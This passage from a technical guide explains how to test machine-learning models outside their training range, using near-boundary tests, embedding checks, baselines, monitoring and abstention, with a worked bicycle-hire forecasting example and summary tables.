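Models that make similar predictions within the training range often diverge just beyond it, so a researcher choosing between several models can hold back cases from the edge of the data's range instead of random ones. For example, the researcher might train each model on days up to 26 °C and compare their errors on days between 26 and 30 °C.

Aguilar and colleagues calculate how wide the strip must be. Suppose two models differ by at most ε inside the range, measured as a root-mean-square difference, and move apart by at least *r* for each unit beyond it. If the test cases are spread evenly over a strip of width δ, the difference there will be at least as large as the difference inside when

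δ ≥ √3 · ε / r

If the two bicycle models differ by 6 hires up to 26 °C and then move apart by 20 hires per degree, the strip must be at least 0.52 °C wide. Even with a strip that wide, a test can pick the wrong model because daily hires are noisy. The formula in Proposition 1 gives the chance that the best test picks the right one, with ε replaced by the difference between the models in the strip. For 25 days spread evenly over 2 degrees and noise of 50 hires, that chance is about 88%. Spreading the 25 days over 4 degrees raises it to 99%.

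The researchers also tested the method on the sine wave. The candidates were a model with periodic inputs, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a model on the raw input. Choosing by the error just past the boundary picked the periodic model in all 300 trials. Cross-validation picked it in 244, or 81.3%, and chose a polynomial in the other 56. Varying the noise over a wide range hardly changed either result.

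The experiment was a favourable case, because one candidate was exactly right and the polynomials become inaccurate soon after the boundary. With real data, every candidate may be wrong, and the method will pick whichever is best near the edge. If hires rise up to 35 °C and then fall, a test between 26 and 30 °C will favour a model that continues to rise. The method also needs enough cases near the edge.

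### Inspect neighbours in the embedding

A network can have high test accuracy despite feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives a small two-class example in which networks performed equally well, although one gave the two classes strongly correlated embeddings.

A researcher can check for this failure using a list of pairs known to differ in ways that matter and a list of changes known to be harmless. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) similarly requires that inputs with different meanings have different embeddings, and describes testing this for chosen features. For the bicycle scheme, the first list might pair dry Mondays with wet Saturdays and rain with snow. The second might contain the same day recorded by two neighbouring weather stations.

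A researcher can judge the distance between two days' embeddings by comparing it with the typical distance between random training days. If that typical distance is 1.0 and a dry Monday is only 0.02 from a wet Saturday, the model barely distinguishes them. If switching weather stations moves a day by 0.6, the model depends on the choice of station, which should not matter. When training does not determine the cosine similarity between embeddings, as in some recommendation models, the researcher should compare predictions instead.

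Someone who knows the task has to list which changes matter and which don't, because the same change can be harmless in one case and important in another. Schreyer and colleagues found that a vertically flipped 8 is still an 8, a flipped 7 is no longer a digit, and a flipped 5 looks like a 2. In their photographs of animals and vehicles, a horizontal flip made little difference.

A training method meant to preserve distances does not replace this inspection. Spectral normalisation, for instance, limits how far a layer can stretch distances, but developers have sometimes applied it to only some of the layers. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that the remaining layers, which rescale the numbers between other layers, could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

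A researcher can also look up the nearest training cases for a sample of new ones. If the new cases are days from this year and most of their neighbours come from the first two years of the records, the neighbours' outcomes may be out of date. This check can miss any difference that nobody thought to list. Researchers also can't use it to tell whether two cases have begun to behave differently unless they have recent outcomes for both.

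### Compare with a baseline and with chosen inputs

A simple baseline shows whether the complex model is worth its extra risk. For bicycle hire, the baseline could be the average for the same weekday over the past four weeks. The engineer should score both models on the same split, chosen to match the intended use. If the complex model clearly beats the baseline on a random split but not on a forward split, where the test data come later than the training data, its advantage depends on something that does not last.

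The same comparison can identify inputs that help only inside the training range. For the map of South American plants, Meyer and colleagues reduced the inputs from 11 to 5, keeping those that lowered the error with matched folds. Removing the other six left R² at 0.71 with random folds but raised it from 0.47 to 0.52 with matched folds, so those inputs had slightly harmed predictions for distant sites. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same folds to choose the inputs and to score the result.

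A researcher can use domain knowledge to choose inputs whose relation to the outcome should hold more widely, such as relative humidity in a warming climate. The model must also be able to use those inputs, which the neural network in the planetary test could not, and it needs enough training data. In experiments with several periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues found a minimum of roughly 4^d training cases for *d* inputs that act together, or about 4,100 for six.

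When there are too many possible inputs to test each one near the boundary, Aguilar and colleagues suggest fitting a short formula to each and measuring its error outside the training range. In four of their experiments, the error was at most 0.012 on their scale for the correct inputs and ranged from about 0.04 to 670,000 for wrong ones. This screening cannot rank inputs when no short polynomial formula describes the process.

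If a model does poorly against the baseline, something is wrong, but the comparison does not identify the cause. A good result may only mean that both models rely on the same outdated relation.

### Label a few cases from the new conditions

A researcher can use a small number of outcomes from the new place or period to answer questions that can't be answered with any amount of old data. In the Mediterranean wildfire study, labels from eight local blocks were enough to restore the embeddings' lead.

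Researchers should choose the cases they label for testing separately from those they label for training, since a case used to train the model can no longer be used to test it. To estimate the error, they should choose cases at random from the intended use, because a convenient sample may miss the hardest ones. Labels for training are most useful where coverage is poor, and Schumacher and colleagues suggest using their counts to plan where to collect new field data.

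A small sample of new data can reveal a large forecast error. If daily hires vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 60, the average error over 30 new days has a standard error of 60/√30, or about 11 hires. That is precise enough to detect forecasts that are 50 hires too high, but not ones that are 10 too high. Thirty days in spring don't show how well the model forecasts in snow or summer heat, or after later changes.

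### Monitor the model and abstain where coverage is poor

After release, the researcher can check immediately whether the training data covers new inputs, and can measure errors as soon as outcomes arrive. Input monitoring can reveal a faulty sensor or a change of units within a day. If the relation between inputs and outcomes shifts while the inputs stay the same, the researcher can detect it only from the outcomes, which take years to arrive for some predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan.

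Researchers should monitor errors by type of case as well as overall. If forecasts are 200 hires too high on Mondays and correct on other days, the average error over a week is 29 hires. If daily noise has a standard deviation of 60 hires, the Monday problem is obvious after one or two Mondays. An error of 20 hires every day would take about 36 days to reach two standard errors.

Stable errors can also be misleading, as on the loan data in TabReD, so it helps to train a new model on recent data from time to time and compare it with the old one. The forecast may also affect the outcome. If a low forecast leads staff to put out too few bicycles, few people will be able to hire one, and the forecast will seem correct.

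Where coverage is poor, the system can abstain by giving no prediction or passing the case to a person. Schreyer and colleagues tested this with a separate digit classifier. Its F1 score, which is 1 when no digits are missed or falsely identified, was 0.99 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on altered ones. After they rejected every image with a SAGE score below 0.05, F1 on the remaining altered images was 0.90.

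Most of the altered images had scores at or near zero, so much of the improvement came from rejecting a large share of them. The researchers had also removed flipped digits that looked like other digits, a kind of image the score cannot detect. All the altered images were artificial, so the test does not show how well SAGE would handle gradual changes over the years.

A stricter threshold also rejects more ordinary cases. A threshold of 0.1 rejected 6.3% of the original training images. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, warn that overestimating uncertainty can make predictions too conservative and the model less useful. A report on a system that abstains should therefore give both the share of cases it accepts and its error on them. A score that covers only selected cases can reward the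 wrong behaviour, as with forecasts of record heat.

Abstaining also requires a fallback. The bicycle scheme still has to decide how many bicycles to put out on a 38 °C day, so staff might use the baseline and keep extra bicycles in reserve. They should record what happens, because these outcomes would be the most useful additions to the training data.

### Ten years of data and a forecast for year eleven

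Suppose the bicycle scheme has ten years of daily records and needs a model to predict daily hires in year eleven from the weather and the day of the week. Three checks give the following results, with errors in hires per day.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Random split of all ten years | Typical error of 64 |
| Training on years 1 to 9, testing on year 10 | Typical error of 96 |
| Coverage of year 10 by years 1 to 9 | 355 of 365 days inside the area of applicability |

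The model looks fine on the random split and the coverage check, but its error on the forward test is 50% higher than on the random split. The engineer then looks at the errors in year ten by day of the week. Many offices had begun to close on Mondays, and the forecasts for those days were 200 hires too high on average. The typical error on other days was 60.

All 52 of those Mondays were inside the area of applicability because their inputs were similar to the training data. Their outcomes had changed, which a coverage check cannot detect. The random split hid the change because the Mondays of year ten made up only 52 of the 3,650 test days.

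The engineer also needs to know whether year 10 was an exception. Training on years 1 to 5 and testing on year 6, then advancing one year at a time, gives four more forward tests. If their errors were 61, 59, 62 and 60, the model normally stays accurate for a year, and the Monday closures were a sudden change. If they were 65, 72, 80 and 88, accuracy has been falling steadily, and year 11 will probably be worse than year 10.

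Retraining on all ten years would not solve the problem, because only one Monday in ten comes from after the change. Monday forecasts would still be about 180 hires too high, and the typical error in a year like the tenth would be about 91 hires. It would be better to add an input for the closures or to estimate the Monday level from year ten alone. With 52 Mondays, that estimate has a standard error of about 8 hires.

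If the four earlier errors were all close to 60, the engineer can expect a typical error of about 60 in year eleven, as long as the offices stay closed on Mondays and nothing else changes. The engineer can test the correction on the first few Mondays of year eleven, but not on year ten, because the correction was made using that year's data. The random split's error of 64 happens to be close to this forecast, but it would have been about the same if nobody had noticed the closures.

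The ten days outside the area of applicability were all hotter than any day in the first nine years. Even if the model predicted them well, they may have come from a single heatwave, so the scheme should flag forecasts for similar or hotter days and leave the decision to staff.

The disagreement could also be reversed. The forward error could be good, at 62, but if the scheme planned to expand into a hilly suburb, only 60% of the new cases might be inside the area of applicability. The forward error would then apply only to that 60%, and the engineer would need some outcomes from the suburb.

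| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written range of use | Knowledge of how people will use the model | Obvious gaps, changed units, announced changes | Unexpected changes, unusual combinations of inputs |
| Coverage in input space | New inputs and training inputs | Unfamiliar cases | Relation shifts, missing inputs |
| Coverage in embedding space, including SAGE | New inputs and a trained network | Unfamiliar images and text | Cases hidden by feature collapse, relation shifts |
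| Random split | Past outcomes | Overfitting, errors in filling gaps | Failures in new places, groups or years |
| Blocked split | Outcomes from several places or groups | Reliance on local patterns | Conditions absent from every block |
| Forward split | Dated outcomes | Shifts that began before the data ended | Later shifts |
| Near-boundary test | Outcomes near the edge of the range | Models that go wrong soon after the edge | Changes further out, errors shared by every candidate |
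| Neighbour inspection | Lists of important and harmless differences | Feature collapse, reliance on irrelevant details | Differences that nobody listed |
| Baseline and chosen inputs | A simple model and domain knowledge | Advantages that do not last | Errors that both models share |
| A few new labels | Some outcomes from the new conditions | Relation shifts, large average errors | Small errors, rare conditions, later changes |
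| Monitoring | New inputs and, later, their outcomes | Faulty inputs at once, relation shifts after a delay | Shifts before outcomes arrive, errors that affect their own outcomes |
| Abstention | A coverage score and a fallback | Predictions for unfamiliar cases | Wrong predictions for familiar-looking cases |
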